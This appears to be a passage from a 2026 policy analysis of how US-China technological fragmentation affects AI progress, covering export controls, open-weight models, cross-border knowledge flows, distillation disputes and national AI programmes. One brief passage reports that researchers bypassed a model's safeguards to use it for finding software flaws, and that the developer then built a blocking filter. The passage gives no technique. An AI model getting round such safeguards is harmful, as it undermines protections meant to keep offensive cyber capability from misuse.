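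The clearest effects of the controls are therefore fairly specific, and include the decision to avoid tensor parallelism, the work on Chinese chips and the size of DeepSeek's cluster. Zhao and colleagues say that V3's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. The general turn to efficiency and openness would probably have happened anyway, perhaps more slowly or with less effort.

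### Why efficiency may not close the gap

An efficient method helps a follower catch up only while its rivals don't have it. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, and the follower invents a method that triples its own efficiency. The leader's advantage falls to 3.3-fold. If the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, the lag shrinks from about 11 months to six. If the follower then publishes the method and the leader adopts it, the advantage returns to tenfold and the lag to 11 months.

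Developers elsewhere read DeepSeek's reports. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the American chipmaker AMD, cites DeepSeek's papers on V2, V3 and V4, though this doesn't prove that AMD copied anything. Better-funded companies are unlikely to ignore a published way to save compute, and closed developers can learn from DeepSeek's reports without publishing equally detailed ones.

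Better chips can make the same method more valuable. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast a model like V3 could produce text for one user if communication between chips were the only limit. The maximum was 67 tokens a second on the network that DeepSeek used, and about 1,200, or 18 times as many, on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips with very fast links. These are theoretical limits that nobody had tested. Speed also matters for training, because reasoning models learn from huge numbers of their own answers.

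Methods that work around slow links between chips or adapt a model to Huawei's hardware are less useful to US developers, so Chinese developers keep more of the benefit. These methods only bring Chinese developers closer to what they could have done with better chips.

Efficiency also has benefits that the lag behind American models doesn't measure. If a Chinese company uses most of its compute to serve customers, as Alibaba's Qwen team did, a smaller cache frees chips for research. Efficiency also lets a country with few chips give more people access to AI, even if the best models are still American.

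### Whether openness makes China more resilient

Open models protect their users from losing access. When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, companies that ran Kimi or DeepSeek on their own servers could keep using them. Closed Chinese models would also have protected Chinese users from an American ban, but open models add protection if a Chinese developer fails, because other companies can keep using its models and adapt them to whichever chips they have.

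Openness also lets developers who are short of compute avoid repeating one another's experiments. DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon, a training algorithm that Moonshot had earlier shown to work for large language models, and K3 uses a version of DeepSeek's compressed attention. If ten companies each had to test such ideas, they would use far more compute in total. This saving is probably the largest benefit of openness for a country that can't buy enough chips.

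But published parameters don't replace the chips that developers need to train much better models. China's open developers also depend partly on American websites. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, is based in New York. China has alternatives, such as AtomGit, which had more than 11 million registered users in July 2026. Chinese developers could keep working together if they moved to these sites, but they might lose some of their foreign users and contributors.

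Chinese models have many foreign users. Xinhua cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems often fetch the same model repeatedly, but some well-known products also rely on Chinese models. Xinhua's *中 오픈웨이트 모델, 글로벌 AI 핵심 기술로 부상* (2026) reports that the American legal-software company Harvey built its model Tenet on Kimi K3. After further training, Tenet completed about twice as many comprehensive legal tasks as K3. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

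Outside developers often improve small models too. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese open models with 1,792 versions modified by other developers. The best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, with the largest gains among models of less than 10 billion parameters. Few people can modify K3, because at 16-bit precision its parameters alone would fill about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users can't run a model that size themselves, but because it is open, they can choose which company runs it for them.

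*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that K3 revived the idea of a US ban on Chinese open models. American companies now have something to lose, because a ban could stop them from offering products built on these models. It couldn't recall the copies that developers already have or stop researchers from using the published methods.

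## How much domestic progress depends on knowledge from abroad

Chinese developers have learned from foreign research throughout the years of chip controls. Like developers everywhere, they have built on the Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, which Google's researchers published in 2017. Developers who are behind advance faster when they can use such work than they would through their own research alone.

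A Chinese model can improve despite US export controls and still depend on knowledge from abroad. Washington mainly restricted chips and chipmaking machines and left most AI research unrestricted, so China's progress since 2022 is poor evidence of how it would fare after a full separation.

### How a follower learns from the leader

Reading about a method takes much less work than discovering it. Suppose ten model designs look equally promising and only one works. A developer that tests them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average, while a developer that has read a paper about the right design needs only one. Open code saves more work, because the developer doesn't have to rebuild the method from a description.

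Knowing that a result is possible also helps, even if its discoverer keeps the method secret. OpenAI said little about how it had trained its first reasoning models, and DeepSeek had to work out a method itself, but it roughly matched o1 with R1 about four months later.

Researchers who return from abroad bring practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and why. They also know people they can ask for advice.

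Distillation transfers capability more directly, because the follower's model learns from finished answers. DeepSeek's R1 paper tested this by distilling DeepSeek's own model. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters solved 47% of a set of competition maths problems after reinforcement learning of its own, and 73% when trained on R1's answers instead. Distillation is better for catching up with the best existing models than for overtaking them, which DeepSeek said might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

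### The break in international science after 1914

The First World War provides the clearest measurement of what researchers lose when they are cut off from foreign knowledge. The war split the leading scientific countries between the Allies and the Central Powers. Afterwards, Allied scientists kept colleagues from Germany and its former allies out of most international conferences and associations, in a boycott that formally ended in 1926.

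Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the entry stamps in Harvard's library to measure how long journals took to arrive. Before the First World War, a German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100.

They then examined references in 160 leading journals. After 1914, the share of references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. References to the enemy camp's prewar research didn't fall disproportionately, so scientists were probably unaware of the new papers rather than unwilling to cite them. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less similar, which suggests the direction of research changed too.

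To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form, they estimated

$$Y_{it} = \beta\,(\text{reliance}_i \times \text{after}_t) + a_i + b_t + \text{controls}$$

where *Y* is the number of papers that scientist *i* published in year *t*, "reliance" is the pre-war share of references in the scientist's field and country that went to the enemy camp's best research, and "after" is 1 from 1914 on and 0 before. The terms *a* and *b* remove lasting differences between scientists and changes that affected everyone in a given year. A negative *β* means that scientists who had relied more on the enemy's research lost more output.

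American biochemists had relied heavily on German work, while American biologists had relied mostly on American and British work. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by 33% relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists, who depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, published 55% less than scientists who had relied only on the best research from home. Losing access to the top 1% of papers did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3%, and the drop in papers published was far larger among the more productive half of scientists. Scientists who had depended on enemy research also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and fewer new concepts that later appeared in patents. Their relative output had not recovered by 1930.

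The war disrupted science in other ways, but the result holds when the researchers leave out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they account for deaths and for fighting on a country's territory. The percentages compare the most dependent fields with others, so they don't measure any country's total loss. Chinese AI researchers have far more first-rate work at home than Italian physicists had in 1914, and they can get a new paper in seconds, so they would probably lose less, unless the most important work was never published.

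### What recent tensions have cost Chinese science

Peacetime restrictions have been much milder. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative against economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned researchers who hadn't disclosed Chinese affiliations or income. American scientists became wary of working with China. The department ended the programme in early 2022.

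Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation*, estimated the harm to Chinese researchers by comparing 23,662 who had worked closely with Americans but not Europeans to others who had worked closely with Europeans but not Americans. After 2018, those with American partners received 6% fewer citations a year and published about 9% fewer papers in leading journals than they otherwise would have. The best researchers had the largest losses. Those who had mainly relied on Americans as senior authors, who usually direct the research, published 23% fewer papers in leading journals, while those whose American partners had played supporting roles were hardly affected.

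Aghion and colleagues also made a rough estimate for China as a whole. Between 2017 and 2021, the share of the country's papers in leading journals that came from US collaborations fell from 12% to 7%. Among the researchers in the study, total losses were about four times the loss of American co-authors' own contributions. Applying this ratio to the whole country gives 20% fewer papers in leading journals and 4% fewer papers overall. These estimates are probably too high, because the ratio comes from the 5% of researchers who depended most on American partners. Chinese science kept growing despite these losses.

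*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Chinese teams cited American papers, using British papers as a comparison. After 2016, the American share of references fell by 6.5%, and by 10% among references to papers from the previous five years. The drop in percentage points was largest for recent papers among the most cited 1%. This pattern suggests that Chinese researchers were using less new American work, not just citing it less. However, researchers in China who had relied on American science published about as much as similar researchers who had relied on British science.

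The two studies are compatible if personal ties matter more than published papers. Scientists who cite fewer American papers can still read them, but losing an American partner means losing that person's advice and practical experience. The Entity List results from Cao and colleagues are consistent with this, since only firms with earlier American collaborators patented less. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because Flynn and colleagues' data end in 2019, too early to capture many projects that scientists decided not to start.

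### Where AI researchers train and work

Tensions also reduced the movement of people. Flynn and colleagues find that after 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and Chinese graduates of American universities became 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States. Many went to other English-speaking countries. The change began before the main visa restrictions and was larger in Republican-leaning states, so a hostile climate probably mattered more than formal rules.

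These figures cover all of science and engineering up to 2019, and AI may have changed more since then. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. A developer can therefore get close to the frontier with mostly home-trained staff, although a few people with foreign experience can teach many others.

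When fewer graduates leave China, it keeps more of them, but fewer later return with knowledge from American laboratories. Whether China gains overall depends on how much graduates can learn there that they can't learn at home, which is probably less than it was ten years ago.

### Two poles in AI research

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, studied almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. They calculated how many joint papers two countries would write if each country chose its partners at random but kept its overall level of international work. The result is a score,

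$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

which is negative if two countries work together less than expected. They calculated a similar score for citations.

The scores for the United States and China have fallen since the 2000s, although the two countries wrote more joint papers and cited each other more. If the expected number of joint papers rose from 1,000 to 3,000 and the actual number from 900 to 2,000, for example, collaboration would more than double but fall further below expectations. The divergence began long before the chip controls, so they can't have started it. Joint research in technical fields has also declined in absolute terms since peaking in 2019, although the United States is still China's largest research partner, according to The Strategist, a site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

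Britain and Germany have become more closely connected to the United States and less to China, while India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland have done the reverse. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both. Ideas can still pass between the United States and China through these countries, even if Americans and Chinese stop working together directly.

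### The distillation dispute

Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic considers this legitimate but objects to competitors training on its models' answers without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude.

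By September, Anthropic was alleging five campaigns to distill Claude, involving nearly 200 million exchanges, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of those exchanges to Alibaba and linked another campaign to Moonshot. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek since early 2025.

The White House science adviser claims that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies. Fable 5 came out the month before K3, so its answers could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training. This doesn't rule out learning from earlier Claude models.

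Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter. The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much a model improved. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, an invented but plausible figure, 200 million exchanges would produce 400 billion tokens. That is less than 3% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so they couldn't replace pre-training. They would still be plentiful for post-training, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models.

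Blocking distillation may already have delayed some Chinese models. The insiders who described the release delays at Z.ai and Moonshot partly blamed American developers' measures against distillation. If they are right, at least some Chinese developers had come to depend on answers from American models. But the insiders were anonymous, and the new limits on rented chips came at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the delays how much distillation contributed.

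### How much slower a cut-off follower would be

The earlier formula for lag can give a rough idea of what losing foreign methods would cost. In that example, physical compute quadruples each year and algorithmic efficiency triples. Suppose the follower keeps adding compute as fast as the leader but loses access to all new foreign methods. If it can find a share *s* of the efficiency gains itself, measured on a logarithmic scale, its lag grows each year by

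$$(1-s)\,\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 12}\ \text{years}$$

| Share of efficiency gains found at home | Follower's yearly efficiency growth | Added lag per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3-fold | None |
| Three quarters | 2.3-fold | 1.3 months |
| Half | 1.7-fold | 2.7 months |
| None | No growth | 5.3 months |

Nobody has measured how much of China's AI progress depends on knowledge from abroad, but studies of other sciences suggest a range. Aghion and colleagues estimate that ending all remaining US collaboration would cut citations to Chinese research by a further 13.6%. If efficiency gains fell by the same proportion, China's lag would grow by less than a month a year. If they fell by 33%, the loss American biochemists suffered after 1914, the lag would grow by almost two months a year, and if they fell by 55%, the loss Italian physicists suffered, by almost three. Papers and citations are only loosely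 related to algorithmic efficiency, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. China's strong research base makes the lower half of the range more likely.

A cut-off follower would also lose distillation (training on the answers of foreign models), which the formula leaves out. This would probably cause a one-time increase in the lag, equal to the head start those answers had given. The follower would also need more compute to produce good training examples itself.

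For comparison, if a follower's physical compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling while its efficiency keeps tripling, it falls 3.3 months further behind each year. On these assumptions, chip restrictions would set China back more than losing foreign research would. But a developer short of chips would probably need other people's methods to keep tripling its efficiency. If it lost access to those methods too, it would fall behind much faster. Researchers who credit scarcity for China's efficient models should therefore check how many of the methods came from abroad.

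Getting foreign knowledge late does less harm than never getting it. If half of the efficiency gains come from abroad and arrive six months late, the lag grows only once, by about 1.3 months. Company secrecy mostly causes this kind of delay, because rivals eventually rediscover the methods or hire someone who knows them.

### Whether anyone could stop the flows

Many papers and open-weight models are already circulating, and governments could stop new ones only if researchers in many countries cooperated, including those in countries that work with both sides. American developers such as Nvidia also publish capable models, and stopping them from doing so would deprive American companies and universities of those models.

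Closed models are easier to restrict because their developers can refuse customers. But even a small share of the exchanges may be enough to learn from. If Anthropic's count is right and blocking had stopped 90% of the exchanges, 20 million would still have got through, 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed for its smaller R1 models. A developer that gets through can also pass on the gains by releasing an open-weight model. If an American company had an 80% chance of stopping each of five developers independently, there would still be a 67% chance that at least one got through.

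Blocking can still be worthwhile, because having fewer answers, and getting them later, makes copying slower and more expensive. Visa rules and limits on joint research can also reduce the transfer of practical experience. But stopping the flow of knowledge completely looks impractical. The most effective restriction is probably the secrecy that leading companies already practise for commercial reasons, though even they can't hide that a new capability exists once they sell it.

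### What the leader stops learning

The United States loses knowledge too. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, began investigating scientists with undisclosed foreign funding, mostly from China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked with other foreign colleagues. Those with Chinese partners published only about 2% fewer biomedical papers afterwards, but their citations fell by about 10%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. Fields more exposed to the investigations grew more slowly in both the United States and China.

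Flynn and colleagues found that researchers of Chinese origin in the United States became 8–11% less productive after 2016 and 10% more likely to stop publishing. Cao and colleagues found that American firms with Chinese collaborators also patented less after the US government sanctioned Chinese firms in their field. The United States also benefits from Chinese students who eventually go home, because they first spend years producing papers and patents in the United States, according to a Quincy Institute brief.

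American researchers used to take little directly from Chinese papers. In Flynn and colleagues' data, less than 2% of the references in American and British papers between 2011 and 2019 were to Chinese work, and the share in American papers didn't fall measurably as tensions grew. The share is probably much higher in AI today. China now publishes almost twice as many of the world's scientific articles as the US, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. *Shifting power asymmetries in scientific teams reveal China's rising leadership* (2025) shows that the proportion of team leaders from Chinese institutions in joint US–Chinese research rose from 30% in 2010 to 45% in 2023.

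If the leader gets a fifth of its efficiency gains from the follower, losing that fifth would cut its efficiency growth from threefold to 2.4-fold a year and slow the growth of its effective compute by about 9% on a logarithmic scale. If the follower lost half of its own efficiency gains at the same time, its lag would grow by 1.7 months a year, compared with 2.7 months if the leader had not slowed. Under these assumptions, a complete break in the flow of knowledge would lengthen China's lag but also slow the world frontier.

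## What fragmentation does to the leading country and to the rest of the world

The leading country loses customers as well as knowledge. The controls have cost American chipmakers sales in China, and critics warn that these companies will eventually have less money to develop better chips for everyone, including American AI developers.

### Lost sales and research budgets

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates what American chipmakers would lose if they could sell nothing in China. In 2024 they sold $318 billion worth of chips, $77 billion of it there. They spend 17.7% of their revenue on research and development (R&D), so the model reduces their R&D by 17.7% of the lost sales, or about $14 billion, which is a quarter of their R&D spending. If Washington cut off only selected companies through the Entity List, the model assumes that sales in China would fall by 10%, which would reduce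 R&D by about $1 billion.

The $14 billion figure is based on a far wider break than Washington has ordered, since it covers ordinary memory, sensors and other chips that American firms can mostly still sell to China. The model also assumes that these firms find no other buyers. That may be true for a sensor designed for Chinese cars, but it is wrong for AI chips while packaging and memory are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the chips to American data centres instead.

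ITIF (2023) warned that Chinese chipmakers would gain from these lost sales. But in the later model, they pick up only $9 billion of the $77 billion in the first year. Most of the rest goes to firms in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan.

*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers the 30 American and allied companies in a leading index of chip shares. It uses their earnings calls to separate the companies that the controls affected from the others, and compares the two years after each set of controls with the two years before.

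| Controls | R&D spending, affected companies | R&D spending, other companies | Patent filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, 2019 | About +30% | About +30% | +21% at affected companies, +12% at others |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | +68% | +27% | Not yet public at the time of the study |

After Huawei's listing, no company's managers told investors that it had reduced innovation. After the 2022 controls, managers remained confident about their research.

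The companies affected in 2022 also gained the most from the AI boom, because they made AI chips or the machines and memory needed to produce them. Their R&D rose by 68%, but it might have risen more without the controls. CSIS acknowledges this and adds that new government subsidies may also have encouraged spending, so the study can't isolate the effect of the controls on R&D.

Nvidia's accounts support the same conclusion. The company's R&D spending rose from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later. It kept rising in 2025, although the restriction on the H20 led to a $4.5 billion charge.

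Export controls have still hurt chipmakers and other exporters. In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Silva and colleagues found that the controls reduced American suppliers' profits, employment and bank lending, and cut their market value by about $130 billion. These findings are compatible with those of CSIS, because a profitable company can earn less and still spend more on research. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that a gradual loss of market share could do more damage over time. The risk would increase if demand for AI chips fell, because American chipmakers would find it harder to replace Chinese customers.

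### Whether rivalry speeds up the frontier

Some people expect fragmentation to speed up American AI through fear of falling behind. A government that thinks China may overtake it might approve power plants faster and regulate less, and investors might tolerate larger losses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of this argument. OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban never became law.

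Abiri considers the argument mistaken because leads in AI disappear within months and well-designed rules need not slow innovation. Companies also have an obvious interest in making this argument. OpenAI's warning shows what the company thought would persuade officials, but its reasons for spending so much on chips may be different.

The timing of that spending suggests that commercial competition matters more. The steepest growth in AI computing power followed the release of ChatGPT, an American product. Microsoft announced $80 billion of spending on AI data centres in early January 2025, more than two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. When investors took notice of R1, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day, because many expected efficient models to need fewer chips. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, responded directly to this Chinese advance by saying that the company would bring some releases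 forward, but releasing finished work sooner doesn't make research much faster.

China's effect on policy is clearer. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington came to combine support for American companies' pursuit of AGI with measures to slow China. The American Enterprise Institute cites a Chinese model that may match Mythos in cybersecurity as a reason for Washington to respond. A Chatham House paper on a possible multipolar AI industry suggests that security concerns could keep AI spending high for longer, because governments might step in if investors lost confidence. Governments have not yet done this, but it is the most plausible way for rivalry to speed up frontier AI progress, since a shortage of money is the most likely cause of slower compute growth around 2030.

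Economists have studied a similar question about companies. *Competition and Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues, 2005) compared patents with profit margins in British industries between 1973 and 1994. Firms innovated most at moderate levels of competition and less at either extreme, an inverted-U relationship.

Their explanation depends on how far apart the competitors are. Suppose a company earns 10 if it is ahead of its rival and nothing if it is behind. If the two are level, each earns 4 under mild competition and 1 under fierce competition. Pulling ahead from level is then worth 6 under mild competition and 9 under fierce competition, while catching up from behind is worth 4 and 1 respectively. Fiercer competition therefore encourages research by companies that are level but discourages it by those that are behind. The pattern isn't universal, as Aamir Hashmi in 2013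 found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data.

American AI developers are closely matched, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ECI within about two months. The two companies already have strong reasons to outdo each other, so a Chinese competitor some months behind probably adds little pressure. If Chinese competition does push American developers to work faster, chip controls reduce that pressure by weakening Chinese developers, unless fear of China grows even as its developers fall behind.

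### Duplicated research and smaller markets

Countries that can't rely on one another's suppliers pay to develop the same things twice. According to Brookings, China is trying to build nearly every major part of the chip supply chain at home. Engineers who reproduce a machine that ASML already sells may help China a lot, but they don't advance the world's best technology unless they find a better design.

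Suppose one bloc runs 100 research projects and the other runs 40, of which 30 repeat work from the first bloc. The world then gets 110 different projects instead of 140. Some duplication is useful while a problem is unsolved. If two independent teams each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. Repeating work that has already succeeded doesn't have this benefit.

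Countries probably duplicate less work on AI models than on chips. Chinese and American developers can still read many of the same papers, and Brookings finds that China's industry and officials concentrate more on efficiency, adoption and robots than on AGI. Research on different problems adds to what the world knows, as long as the results still cross borders.

A divided market also leaves fewer customers to share fixed costs. China accounts for 24% of world chip demand. If a chip costs $3 billion to develop and sells three million units, each unit has to cover $1,000 of that cost. If the chipmaker loses 24% of those sales, each remaining unit has to cover about $1,300. Sales elsewhere would need to grow by 32% to compensate, which is easy in a boom but hard in a mature market. AI developers have less to lose than chipmakers because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China.

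Incompatible standards also create extra engineering work. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, need reworking before they run well on Huawei's chips. Z.ai's engineers prepared GLM-5 for seven Chinese chip platforms, and they could have spent some of that time improving the model. American companies would face similar work if a US ban forced them to replace Chinese open models.

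### What economic models predict

*Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, an International Monetary Fund paper (Cerdeiro et al., 2021), estimates that a technological split would lead to losses of around 5% of GDP for many economies. The estimate combines the effects of less trade, a less efficient mix of industries and slower diffusion of foreign knowledge.

*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, a 2022 World Trade Organization paper by Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers, models a world divided into an eastern and a western bloc. Producers in the model learn from the imported goods they use, so trade barriers also block ideas. Some regions lose as much as 12% of their welfare, and poorer regions lose the most. The losses are much smaller if ideas don't travel with goods. The assumption that ideas travel with goods suits machinery better than AI, because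 researchers can download a paper or an open-weight model without importing anything.

A newer model deals with AI directly. Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, treat data centres, chips and models as a special kind of capital that countries trade. Investing across borders has a cost that rises with the political distance between two countries, *G*, which runs from 0 to 1:

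$$\kappa(G) = \bar{\kappa}\,(1+\gamma G)$$

When *G* rises, less capital reaches countries that are behind in AI, and their currencies weaken, which makes imported AI capital more expensive. Companies there also find it harder to borrow, so they invest and hire less. The table shows the resulting changes in lifetime consumption if AI can easily replace labour.

| Group of countries | *G* = 0.3 | *G* = 0.5 | *G* = 0.9 |
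|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI | −0.21% | −0.57% | −1.86% |
| Behind in AI | −1.35% | −2.92% | −6.48% |
| Connectors, which trade with both blocs | +0.51% | +0.72% | +0.08% |

The numbers for severe fragmentation are doubtful. With the paper's estimates, $\bar{\kappa}$ = 0.0102 and *γ* = 0.0513, the cost rises by only about 3% between *G* = 0.3 and *G* = 0.9, but in the paper's text it almost quadruples. A 3% rise is unlikely to make losses five times as large. The ranking of countries is more plausible, but depends partly on the assumption that companies in lagging countries can borrow less.

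Toledo and Montes-Rojas also take the progress of AI technology as given, so fragmentation can't change it in their model. The model may help predict which countries would benefit less from AI, but not whether the frontier would slow down. The IMF and WTO models don't predict that either, because they measure income or welfare for whole economies.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

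Washington designed its chip controls mainly with China in mind, but in June 2026 it also cut its allies off from two American AI models. Anthropic released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the government ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had applied export controls to chips before, but never to an AI model.

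Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to work by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

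The order could have slowed frontier AI development if it had lasted. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* points out that foreign employees are crucial to developing American models, and compares keeping the controls to telling Anthropic to stop making new models. The government exempted Anthropic's foreign staff on 26 June, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The two weeks before the exemption were too short to affect any measure of AI progress, but the order shows that rivalry and security concerns can hold back the leading country's own companies.

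AI Frontiers judged the immediate harm to Europe small, because other models were good enough for most purposes. Politicians still reacted strongly. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security.

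The push for national AI began before the withdrawal. The European Commission published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission hasn't settled where the money will come from. Even the full amount would be about $49 billion a year, roughly 5% of what the world was spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

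### What national AI programmes can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that training a single frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. Many governments could afford that once, but they would find it much harder to keep up. If costs keep growing 2.8-fold a year, a government that spends $1 billion on a frontier model will need almost $8 billion for an equivalent effort two years later. It will also need experienced researchers and a large cluster of chips for experiments. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs almost $40 billion.

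| Programme | Plan | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €200 billion target for AI investment, including "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips, expensive electricity |
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion reportedly invested at home and abroad since early 2024; a five-gigawatt campus; Falcon open-weight models | American chips and export conditions |
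| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion planned for 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American technology and rules |
| India | Government-supported models such as Sarvam for Indian languages; a supercomputer financed by the UAE | Foreign capital and chips |

In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI gigafactories for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. If each has 100,000 chips, they will have 700,000 in total, while SpaceX's AI division already has about 550,000 at a single site, Colossus 2. Europe could probably train a good model with these chips, but it would have to concentrate them on one project to come close to a leading American developer, which is difficult when several countries and companies expect a share.

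The Gulf states have more money and energy, and their projects are closely tied to American companies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Gulf data centres could therefore help advance frontier AI development in America by supplying electricity and capital. They are much less useful as protection against an American ban, because Washington can attach conditions to their chips.

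India's language models mostly make existing methods useful to people whom the largest developers serve less well, rather than duplicating or advancing frontier models. Adapting existing methods may be a better use of a limited budget than building a national copy of Claude, and it costs much less. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to national languages or important fields costs less than $10 million. A country could build its own facilities to run such models for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

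The fallback would be weaker than the best closed models, at least for cybersecurity. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on a simulated 32-step attack. K3 got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. A government would also need people and chips to run such a model.

While chip packaging and memory are scarce, national programmes also compete with the leading developers for chips. If Europe buys 700,000 chips that would otherwise have gone to American developers, those developers slow down slightly, but the world eventually has more computing power if Europe's orders persuade suppliers to build more factories. Suppliers now need years to increase chip production and only months to redirect chips to other buyers, so American developers would be slowed before any new factories added to supply.

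Satellite navigation may be a precedent for fragmentation in AI. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that America's ability to deny others the GPS signal encouraged Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. Much of that work duplicated GPS, but many phones now combine several of these systems to get a more reliable position than GPS alone provides. National AI programmes would bring a similar benefit only if people in other countries could use the results. Chatham House expects a wider range of countries to develop competitive AI industries, partly through defence spending, but calls its projections speculative.

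### The effect on world progress

So far, fragmentation has probably changed the pace of frontier AI very little, and it could have either sped it up or slowed it down. American chip research has grown, and the leading developers have kept adding compute and can still read Chinese papers. Any boost from geopolitical rivalry is hard to separate from the effect of competition among American companies. There are early signs of other harms. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, although visa policy, better jobs elsewhere and other causes may explain much of it.

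A complete break would more likely slow the frontier. In the earlier example, the leader lost a fifth of its efficiency gains when it lost access to the follower's ideas. To make up for this, it would have to grow its compute fivefold a year instead of fourfold. It would need about 25% more compute than planned after one year and 55% more after two.

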